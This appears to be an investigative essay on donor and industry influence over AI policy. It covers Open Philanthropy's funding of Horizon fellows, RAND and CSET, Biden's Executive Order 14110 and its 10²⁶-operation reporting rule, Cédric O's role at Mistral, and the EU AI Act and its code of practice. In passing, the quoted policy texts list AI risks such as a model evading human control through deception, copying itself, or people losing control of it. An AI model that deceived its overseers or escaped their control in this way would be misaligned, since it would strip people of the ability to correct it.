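The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds for government work and pays them during their first year or two in government. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, was a contractor at OpenAI for a few months and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He said in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023) that CSET had found it risky to hire technical experts who knew nothing about policy, and that he had few training programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy housed his fellowship project at first and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and started looking for other donors.

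Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training and then talk to offices that might want them. If a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow. In 2023 most received $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot said these salaries were far below private-sector pay, but that he did not want to attract people who would later turn down a government salary.

By October 2023, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Bordelon's first article. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised that article for Fortune. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was then leading Congress's work on AI with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a fellow working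 on AI or a related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had recently proposed licensing AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee.

These offices were the most likely to write an AI law. Congress did not pass one, and Blumenthal's licensing plan did not advance, so the fellows' placement is stronger evidence of their access than of their results.

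Few rules kept fellows away from subjects that mattered to their funders. Horizon turns down donors who want to influence particular policies, takes no policy positions and lets the fellow and the host office decide what the fellow works on. The Senate requires outsiders who work full-time in an office for more than 90 days a year to accept the same code of conduct as its own staff. That code bars them from using their position to advance legislation meant mainly to enrich themselves, their family or a narrow group to which they belong. The House tells offices not to give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsoring organisation. But the sponsor here was Horizon, which sells nothing, and Moskovitz, who held Anthropic shares, was a funder rather than the sponsor. Offices usually wanted fellows to work on AI bills, and a fellow who owned no AI shares could do so full-time.

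The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* examined what the fellows had achieved. According to Horizon, one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked to support export controls, and another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. In August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had earlier hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Someone close to Horizon said that the fellows disagreed with one another about export controls and effective altruism, and that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

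Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described the arrangement as the AI industry placing its staff in Congress, where they might write new laws, and said, "That is a conflict of interest." Horizon was not an industry body, although some of its fellows had worked for AI companies. Stretton made a stronger point when he said that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon's rules did not prevent them from doing so.

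Horizon has grown a great deal since. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Between 2022 and 2024 it received $30.1 million from 11 grant-makers, according to tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage charitable accounts for other people, so the filings do not identify the donors of nearly half the money. Horizon accepts nothing from governments or corporations, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), but an AI company's founder or employee could still give through one of these accounts. By 2025 Horizon counted more than 85 current and former fellows. A notice posted by Rutgers invites applications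 from people who can start work by August 2027.

### RAND's grants and its work for the White House

RAND is a nonprofit that has advised the US government since the 1940s and runs four research centres for it. Jason Matheny became RAND's chief executive in 2022. He had founded CSET and then spent 15 months in senior posts in the Biden White House. Jeff Alstott, who had worked on technology at the White House and the National Security Council, also moved to RAND.

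In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend as Matheny saw fit, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). He used it to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million on the same terms in October. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China as further uses. RAND has received more since, including $6 million for its Technology and Security Policy Center and a further $2.5 million in May 2025.

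Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance, recommended the October 2023 gift. He was also a director of Anthropic until 2024, when he left to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. Matheny had just become one of five trustees who would gradually gain the power to choose most of that board. So both the person who recommended Open Philanthropy's largest gift to RAND and the person who would spend it held positions in Anthropic's governance at the time. This was a closer tie to the company than Moskovitz's shares. A reasonable onlooker could have asked whether Anthropic wanted the gift or benefited from it, though neither position shows that it did.

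On 19 September 2023 Alstott testified before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. *Advanced Technology* (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2023) lists three witnesses. Two of them, Alstott from RAND and Dewey Murdick from CSET, came from organisations with large grants from Open Philanthropy. In his three-page written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), Alstott warned that existing AI models could already help people outside governments to plan biological attacks, and that without safeguards a single person might eventually be able to cause a pandemic. He made six recommendations and wanted the government to oversee the chips used for AI, the training of models and their release.

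Biden signed Executive Order 14110 six weeks later. About a week before the signing, Matheny told RAND staff at an internal meeting that the organisation's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner. Bordelon reported in December that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House substantial written drafts, mainly for Section 4, which covers safety and security. RAND's spokesman described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. In both accounts, RAND advised on the text before Biden signed it. They differ on how much RAND wrote, which outsiders cannot determine without the drafts.

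Bordelon also obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees objected to RAND's work on AI. Some worried that, having taken Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy. Bordelon told his colleague Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that he saw nothing unusual in officials moving from the White House to a think tank. He was bothered instead by their link to a movement that he associated with the leading AI companies, and by the amount of money behind it.

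RAND said that Open Philanthropy's funding did not affect the substance of its recommendations. As Bordelon understood it, the grants came with few conditions beyond a subject to work on, but he thought this was enough to shape the debate. Think tanks would study existential risk because money was available for it, and analysts who doubted its importance would hesitate to say so publicly in case they needed a grant later. RAND's denial does not address this criticism, but the criticism is also hard to test because analysts who stay silent leave little evidence.

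He thought most effective altruists sincerely feared AI, and reported some critics' view that the fear was a deliberate distraction from privacy, bias and copyright. The order fits that theory poorly because its eight principles include workers' interests, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, and RAND's reported drafting was mainly in the section on safety and security.

### What companies had to report

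The rule that attracted most attention required AI developers to report to the government on their most powerful models. Biden imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied the rule to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such a risk: a model might find and exploit weaknesses in software, evade human control through deception, or make it much easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anderljung and colleagues had used similar examples earlier that year in the proposal that reached Downing Street.

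Officials could not know in advance which models had these abilities, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department worked out something better, a developer had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the training total at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words on which it trains. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶ operations.

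No model in 2023 reached that threshold. Alstott, who used the same number, said it was several times the size of any AI system so far, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of it. By similar estimates, the first publicly known models to pass the threshold came out in early 2025. The rule still mattered from the start because it covered companies planning such models.

These companies had to give the government three kinds of information:

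- their current and planned training work, and how they were protecting it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters after training), and how the company was securing them;
- the results of safety tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety goals.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The rule did not require a licence or other permission to train or release a model.

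Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, whether or not they were training anything. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second at a single data centre with fast connections between its machines. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in 11.6 days. A cluster that size would need roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip in 2023, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

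An H100 chip used at a realistic 40% of its capacity performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so reaching the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 to $4 an hour, that is $140 million to $280 million for one training run. Only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and perhaps a few others could afford this, and any company that could was also able to afford to write a report. The initial rule therefore burdened mainly the largest developers and gave them little protection from start-ups, which did not have to report.

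The burden might have spread in two ways. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the 10²⁶ for other models. On the same assumptions, reaching it would cost $140,000 to $280,000, which a small biotech company could afford. As chips improved, more companies would also have been able to reach 10²⁶, unless the Commerce Department raised the figure. The order required the department to keep the thresholds under review, but a start-up could not be sure whether it would raise or lower them.

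In September 2024 the department proposed putting the rule into permanent regulations, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have had to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the computing thresholds. Under the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, officials instead decide which models count by judging their ability to carry out cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

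### How closely the order followed Alstott's advice

Senator Ted Cruz later wrote that Biden's order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, but a comparison of the two texts does not support his claim.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters (for example, more than 10,000 advanced chips) report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Set a reporting threshold several times higher; told Commerce to propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models; set no general security duty for clusters |
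| Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft and leaks | Used the same number, but only made developers tell the government what protections they had |
| Independent assessors examine these models before training, during it and before release, and unsafe models can be held back | Made developers report test results; gave nobody the power to stop a release |
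| Companies and government share safety problems in a "safe harbor" | Contained nothing like this in its section on safety and security |
| Companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines for it, check their customers | Told officials to write a framework encouraging such checks, and made federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that follow it |
| Companies screen synthetic DNA above a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) for dangerous sequences | Included screening in the same framework, with tests of how well it works, but set no minimum length |

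Section 4 of the order covers five of the six subjects, but the order did not adopt any of the recommendations in full. The closest matches are the figure of 10²⁶ and the plan for synthetic DNA. The shared figure is good evidence of a common source, and together with Matheny's remark it makes RAND's influence hard to doubt. But Alstott may not have originated the figure, since he and the officials could have taken it from earlier discussions.

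Alstott had asked for much stricter rules for AI developers than the order imposed. He compared the independent assessments he proposed to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. A similar system for AI could have delayed a company's most valuable product. The White House kept the reporting requirement but not the power to intervene. Proposing such strict rules would have been an odd way for RAND to serve Anthropic or OpenAI, unless the companies wanted them to keep out competitors, and the order did not include such rules.

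### The documents on Matheny, Buchanan and CSET

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published details from documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny hired Ben Buchanan and asked him to help with the administration's AI policy. Buchanan was running a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, Matheny's old think tank. Matheny hired him through the IPA assignment described earlier, under which Georgetown kept paying Buchanan.

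CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy. The grants began in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so Open Philanthropy cannot have started funding the think tank to help that company. But Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic by the time Buchanan was working in the White House.

Buchanan's best-known work there was on the October 2022 export controls, which restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the policy. Soon after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, Anthropic wrote to his administration in favour of keeping the controls. The newspaper presented this as a case of people with links to a technology investor pursuing policies that his company wanted.

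The controls probably suited Anthropic, because they held back Chinese competitors. They also cost Nvidia sales, and national security hawks in both parties had their own reasons to support them, since China could use advanced chips for military AI. AI companies did not all agree about chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that a shortage of them is not what limits American firms. Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the decision, so it is not evidence of what influenced Buchanan when he made his case. The documents establish who hired and paid him but include no request from Anthropic or Open Philanthropy, and the newspaper accepted that his ties did not mean CSET or its donors were dictating his views.

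The article adds that the Trump administration eventually rescinded the rule on chip exports. This seems to refer to a broader rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days and the Commerce Department withdrew in May 2025, not to the 2022 controls.

Buchanan replied that he had spent his career working to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. He said that Congress had created IPA assignments to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used them to hire AI experts. He was on leave from a professorship, which fits that purpose. The newspaper also asked RAND for Matheny's comments but reported none.

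Moskovitz kept his personal stake in Anthropic until 2025, when it was worth about $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner. By then Buchanan had left the White House, Horizon had placed its first fellows, and Biden's order had been revoked. Throughout the time these advisers were shaping Biden's policy, their main donor stood to gain personally if Anthropic did well.

### Senator Cruz's letter

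Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024 to demand documents about RAND's role in the order. The letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) is the most detailed accusation by an elected politician, and it contains both accurate claims and serious mistakes.

Cruz was right that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 and that RAND had helped with the order. He wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" this, although Matheny was speaking at an internal staff meeting. He was also right that Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time for RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

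Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI. This is wrong. Moskovitz and Tuna made their fortune from Facebook, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI funded or controlled Open Philanthropy, which itself gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Cruz could have made a strong argument from the real connections, which included Moskovitz's shares and Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board, but he mentioned neither.

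Cruz also told Matheny that "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Matheny had left nine months earlier, in December 2023. He stepped down to prevent any conflict with RAND's policy work, according to a notice from Anthropic quoted in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Cruz's source was the company's original announcement of September 2023, which still listed Matheny.

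The better point is that Matheny was an Anthropic trustee when Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Anthropic had published *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* on 19 September, the day Alstott testified. If Matheny's position could conflict with RAND's policy work in December, it could also have done so in October, when that work mattered most. The conflict was not a simple financial one, since Anthropic described its trustees as "financially disinterested" and their job was to balance shareholders' interests against the public's. But a trustee takes on a duty to a particular company's mission, and RAND was advising the government on rules for that company and its rivals. Matheny left the trust in the same month that Politico published its article on RAND and the order. The notice of his departure does not give the day, so it is unclear which came first.

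Cruz described a much broader rule than the one Biden signed. He warned that the government would monitor every company "developing, or even considering developing" an AI model, and did not mention the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He also presented the order as a plan to censor Americans' speech. The passages in Section 4 on AI-generated content directed officials to study ways of labelling it and to label the government's own material, but did not restrict what the public could post.

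He complained that Horizon placed AI staff in government. According to Lazzaro's summary of Politico's reporting, a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy had been working at his own committee, Senate Commerce, the previous year. Lazzaro did not say which party the fellow worked for.

### The case for these advisers

Their defenders start from the government's shortage of expertise. Matheny told senators in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) that judging the threats from AI required knowledge concentrated in private companies. Zwetsloot made a similar case for Horizon, saying that society could not rely on companies to govern AI and that government needed independent experts it could not easily recruit. In November 2025, the think tank CNAS (2025) still found technical expertise "concentrated in a handful of companies" and the government trying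 to catch up. CNAS has an industry tie of its own, since its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, joined Anthropic's trust.

This is a good reason for the government to hire people like Buchanan and Horizon's fellows, but a weaker one for a donor with a stake in an AI company to pay for them. Congress could have paid fellows $105,000 a year itself. Zwetsloot agreed that fellowships were no long-term solution and that the government needed its own permanent experts.

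Defenders also argue that donors choose people who already agree with them. Matheny had worked on the dangers of new technology long before Anthropic existed, and Open Philanthropy said it made its first gift to RAND because of his record. If he would have given the same advice anyway, the money did not change his mind, which is a strong answer to the charge that donors bought his opinions. However, donors can influence policy without changing anyone's mind, by paying for people with some views to have a large staff and a place in a senator's office while people with other views have neither. Bordelon found think-tank researchers who expected AI to develop much like other technologies and were frustrated that few donors would fund that view.

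Nobody has shown that any of these advisers broke the law. Buchanan says he followed every rule, Horizon has a written policy on its independence from donors, and Matheny gave up his position at Anthropic without a complaint forcing him to. But the rules that applied to the fellows and to Buchanan did not cover a donor's investments, so following them does not settle whether those investments created a conflict of interest.

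The practice is also common in Washington. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon beside fellowships from the Geological Society of America, a veterans' group and many others. By the time of the Washington Examiner's investigation, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had recruited fellows too. Open Philanthropy was also not the first technology donor to pay for help in the Biden White House. Schmidt Futures was the philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, who was heavily invested in AI. It indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022).

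Horizon's spending was also small compared with corporate lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times what Horizon spent in its first independent year. But a fellow works in the office and sees drafts, while a lobbyist has to register and request meetings. Senators who took on a fellow knew who was paying and could ignore the fellow's advice. The public often did not know who was paying, even though the rules on conflicts of interest were supposed to protect the public's interest.

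### Repeal

In an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quoted in his letter, RAND researchers Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider permanent laws. Congress had not acted when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later, Trump told officials to review every policy and regulation adopted under the order, according to the Federal Register (2025). The Commerce Department had not finished its rule on quarterly reports.

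## France, Mistral and the EU AI Act

The advisers in London and Washington mostly wanted governments to do more about frontier AI, but Cédric O, a former French digital minister, opposed binding EU rules for the most capable models. In 2023 he advised the French government on AI while also advising the start-up Mistral AI, in which he owned shares, on public affairs. American technology investors in Donald Trump's White House later opposed such rules too.

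### From minister to co-founder

O was a founding member of Emmanuel Macron's political movement, according to his biography at the Prairie Institute, a Paris centre for AI research. He advised Macron on the digital economy from 2017, became digital minister in March 2019 and left the government in May 2022. Two months later he founded Nopeunteo, a consulting firm of which he is the only shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024).

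Through this firm he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023. He also advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, according to his sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, wrote that his shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. That was probably their value on paper. Investors valued Mistral at about €2 billion in December 2023, so €23 million would have been a little over 1% of the company. Founders usually pay a nominal price for their shares, and if he did, nearly all of the €23 million was gain.

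If he kept the stake, it would be worth several times more now. Investors valued Mistral at €5.8 billion in 2024, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025), and a later round valued it at $24 billion, according to Euronext's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. When the inquiry asked O to declare his interests in May 2026, he said he had co-founded Mistral but not whether he still owned part of it.

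The French state also had a stake in Mistral through its public investment bank, which invested in the company's first two funding rounds and kept the amounts confidential, as Electron Libre's *The BPI's Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* reported. French ministers therefore had a financial reason to want Mistral to succeed, regardless of what O told them.

### What the transparency authority allowed

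French ministers need clearance from the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), the country's transparency authority, to take paid work in business within three years of leaving office. The criminal code also forbids them to work for, advise or invest in a company that they supervised, contracted with or gave official opinions on in the previous three years. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a €200,000 fine.

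This law can be strict. In November 2022 the authority stopped O from joining the board of Atos, a French computing company, because his office had advised on several state grants to it. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) lists grants for quantum computing, 5G and cloud services. But a minister can shape policy for a whole industry and then co-found a company in it without breaking this law. Mistral was founded eleven months after O left office, so he could not have supervised it or advised on its grants.

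HATVP's ruling on O's consulting business, *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), barred him only from owning stakes in companies he had dealt with as minister. HATVP suggested that he consult it before investing in any other digital company. Corporate Europe Observatory and Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* both wrongly reported that HATVP had banned him from owning shares in technology companies.

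The ruling restricted lobbying more tightly. It barred O from approaching the ministries for the economy, finance or digital affairs on behalf of his business until 20 May 2025. It also barred him from approaching ministers who had served alongside him, or former aides still in public posts, until three years after they had stopped working together. But the conditions did not mention the president, who is not a member of the government under the French constitution. Nor did they mention the EU's institutions, so O was free to lobby the European Commission about the AI Act. Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office in the summer of 2023 and put him in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe.

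In September 2023 Élisabeth Borne, the prime minister, appointed O to a committee on generative AI. Its other members included Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and people from Meta, Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes. O was barred from lobbying Borne for Mistral because they had been ministers together, but she could still ask for his advice on the industry in which he held shares. The ban covered approaches he made in his private work, and arguably did not cover a seat offered by the government.

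On 7 November 2023, as the AI Act talks neared their end, the authority restated the lobbying ban in an opinion on another post, at a technical school (HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023)). It confirmed to Electron Libre that it had opened a file on O by June 2024, but it does not appear to have published a result. That September it cleared him, on similar conditions, to run a new education company in which he would own 49.5% (HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024)).

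The authority had promised to monitor his compliance. France's audit court, the Cour des comptes, later found in *Les mobilités entre les secteurs public et privé* (2025) that officials monitored such conditions haphazardly and very rarely punished breaches. HATVP (2026) accepted in its own review that follow-up could improve.

### The dispute over foundation models

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate AI according to how it was used. A company using AI to screen job applicants, for instance, would face stricter rules than one using it to filter spam. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme easily because one model could have thousands of uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of foundation models as well. O then helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would harm Europe's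 competitiveness and "technological sovereignty".

By October the negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most capable. Spain, which chaired the talks for the member states, proposed this as a compromise. France, Germany and Italy rejected it, and in November they set out their alternative in a joint paper, which Reuters covered in *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (Inquirer, 2023).

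The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". A code would bind only the companies that chose to sign it, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. There would be no sanctions at first. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model and how they had tested it. The governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI "rather than in the technology itself", according to TechInformed.

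| Proposal | Duties for general-purpose models | Extra duties for the most capable |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Assess and reduce foreseeable risks to safety, fundamental rights and democracy; register the model | None, as the main duties covered every foundation model |
| Spain's compromise, October 2023 | Document the model and its training | Tests by outside experts, independent audits and a system for reducing risks |
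| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Publish model cards under a code of conduct | None |
| Final Act | Document the model, follow copyright law and summarise the training data | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft |

Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", and so falls under the extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers who break the rules face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

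Corporate Europe Observatory called the result a major victory for the big developers. It pointed out that most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed were gone, including checks on fundamental rights, and that only GPT-4 was then above the threshold. Mensch said the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Developers who release a model openly, as Mistral often did, are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model passes the threshold.

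But the three governments had asked for no legal duties on models at all, and they did not get that. Within days Macron complained that Europe might end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent" (Brussels Signal, 2023). Industry lobbying probably weakened the rules for ordinary models a good deal and those for the most capable models much less.

O's part in this is hard to isolate. Macron had invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace, and Dust's founder wrote afterwards that the state had acted within a week on something he had said. This shows how open Macron was to AI founders, with or without O. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and pressed them to regulate applications of AI but not the models themselves. The German government adopted that argument,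 which O's influence cannot explain.

Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Le Monde (2023) that large companies had an interest in focusing the debate on existential and distant risks because it distracted from more immediate problems. Mistral evidently had the opposite interest. The French government similarly played down grave dangers from AI while signing international declarations about them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), which said France "almost sank" the Act.

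### Breton's criticism and O's defence

Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the Act, said in November 2023 that Mistral was lobbying for its own business and not for the public interest, according to HyScaler. In December, the French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the Senate that O and Mistral had influenced the government's position to weaken the law, PYMNTS reported. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, denied this and pointed to the transparency authority's role in preventing conflicts of interest. His answer was weak because the authority's conditions allowed O to own the shares and the government itself had put him on its committee. However, Corporate Europe Observatory, which described O as Mistral's main lobbyist, did not identify any meeting between him and anyone he was barred from approaching.

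Critics also doubted that Mistral's success would make Europe more independent. During the AI Act talks, Baracchi Bonvicini (2023) accused the three governments of representing "non-European interests". In February 2024, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral and a deal to sell its models through Microsoft's cloud service. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* found that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while lobbying for looser rules. In Reuters' *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says* (2024), a French finance ministry official said the government had not known about the deal beforehand. The investment was less than 1% of Mistral's value, too little to give Microsoft control, but Mistral now partly depended on an American company to reach customers.

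O gave his fullest defence at the hearing in May 2026. He argued that Europe could not protect its values through regulation alone, because rules always arrive too late, and that it needed companies able to stand up to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought the greatest obstacle was money. He considered the original AI Act broadly satisfactory but objected to the rules for models, which he said the Commission had rushed into after the 2023 open letter that Elon Musk signed.

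He compared a model to a hammer, saying that the law punishes people for hitting others with one but does not regulate hammers. Cyrielle Chatelain, who was leading the questioning, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. The main practical argument for putting duties on the model's developer is that a company building a product on someone else's model has few means of finding or removing a dangerous ability inside it.

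Some of O's other points do not match the Act. He said developers of models above the threshold must ask for authorisation, but they only have to notify the Commission. He worried about a powerful model that a weather service might use to study clouds, but a model built only for that is not general-purpose. He also thought the rules would hurt small companies. At the prices used earlier for Biden's threshold, training with 10²⁵ operations would have cost roughly $14 million to $28 million in 2023. Few firms with ten employees could afford that, though Mistral could, having raised about €100 million in its first round.

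When Chatelain suggested that his views had shifted after he joined Mistral, O answered that they had not changed at all. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him saying at a conference in 2022, while he was still a minister, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." The quote is consistent with his answer if he meant regulation of uses. He told the inquiry that he regretted the delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses, including those involving children, even though the rules would burden his new company. That supports his claim to be sincere, but he could have been sincere and still had a conflict of interest in 2023.

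Breton had testified to the same inquiry four weeks earlier. He said that people he knew well, whose interests were perhaps too aligned with American positions, had sometimes influenced how France received the Act (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 26* (2026)). He did not name them, and he was defending a law he had proposed himself.

### Writing the code of practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in a few lines and leaves the details to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a developer a simple way to show that it complies. This arrangement resembled what France, Germany and Italy had wanted, except that a company that refused to sign would still be subject to the law and its fines.

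The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the code, which began in September 2024. It appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text, while nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. The chairs had to be independent of the developers, so their employees could comment on the code but not write it.

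This did not exclude every tie discussed so far. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, was not an employee of any developer, but he had worked with company employees on the proposal that reached Downing Street in 2023.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained to the EU Ombudsman about what they considered conflicts of interest among the consultants helping the Commission with the code. According to Euronews (2025), the Ombudsman had already warned the Commission in a 2020 case about giving policy contracts to firms with a vested interest in the relevant market. Strict standards for the chairs would be of limited use if the people supporting them had clients among the developers.

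Developers also got separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission could justify this because developers would have to follow the code and knew their models best. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that the two campaign groups said this arrangement gave companies "structural advantages" and had weakened the text. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* names Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies accused of having privileged access. The Commission denied that companies had more access than others. But Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission had again given a few leading American firms special access near the end of drafting.

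The companies complained too. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. A technology industry association argued on its website, Project DISCO, that the drafting had gone "off track early in the process". The US government wrote to the Commission to object.

The changes between drafts are better evidence of whether the chairs struck the right balance than the complaints from both sides. The third draft, of March 2025, made it optional for developers to assess some risks, including large-scale discrimination. Reporters Without Borders left the process, and the four main groups in Parliament warned that the code was being diluted, according to De La Feld (2025). The final version requires developers of the most capable models to assess four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological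 and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and people losing control of the model. So the drafters kept assessment mandatory for the risks closest to existential risk, but not for some risks to fundamental rights.

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. By the end of the month, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had agreed to sign, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Mistral, which had opposed binding rules for models in 2023, accepted a code that covers loss of human control.

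### The rules in late 2026

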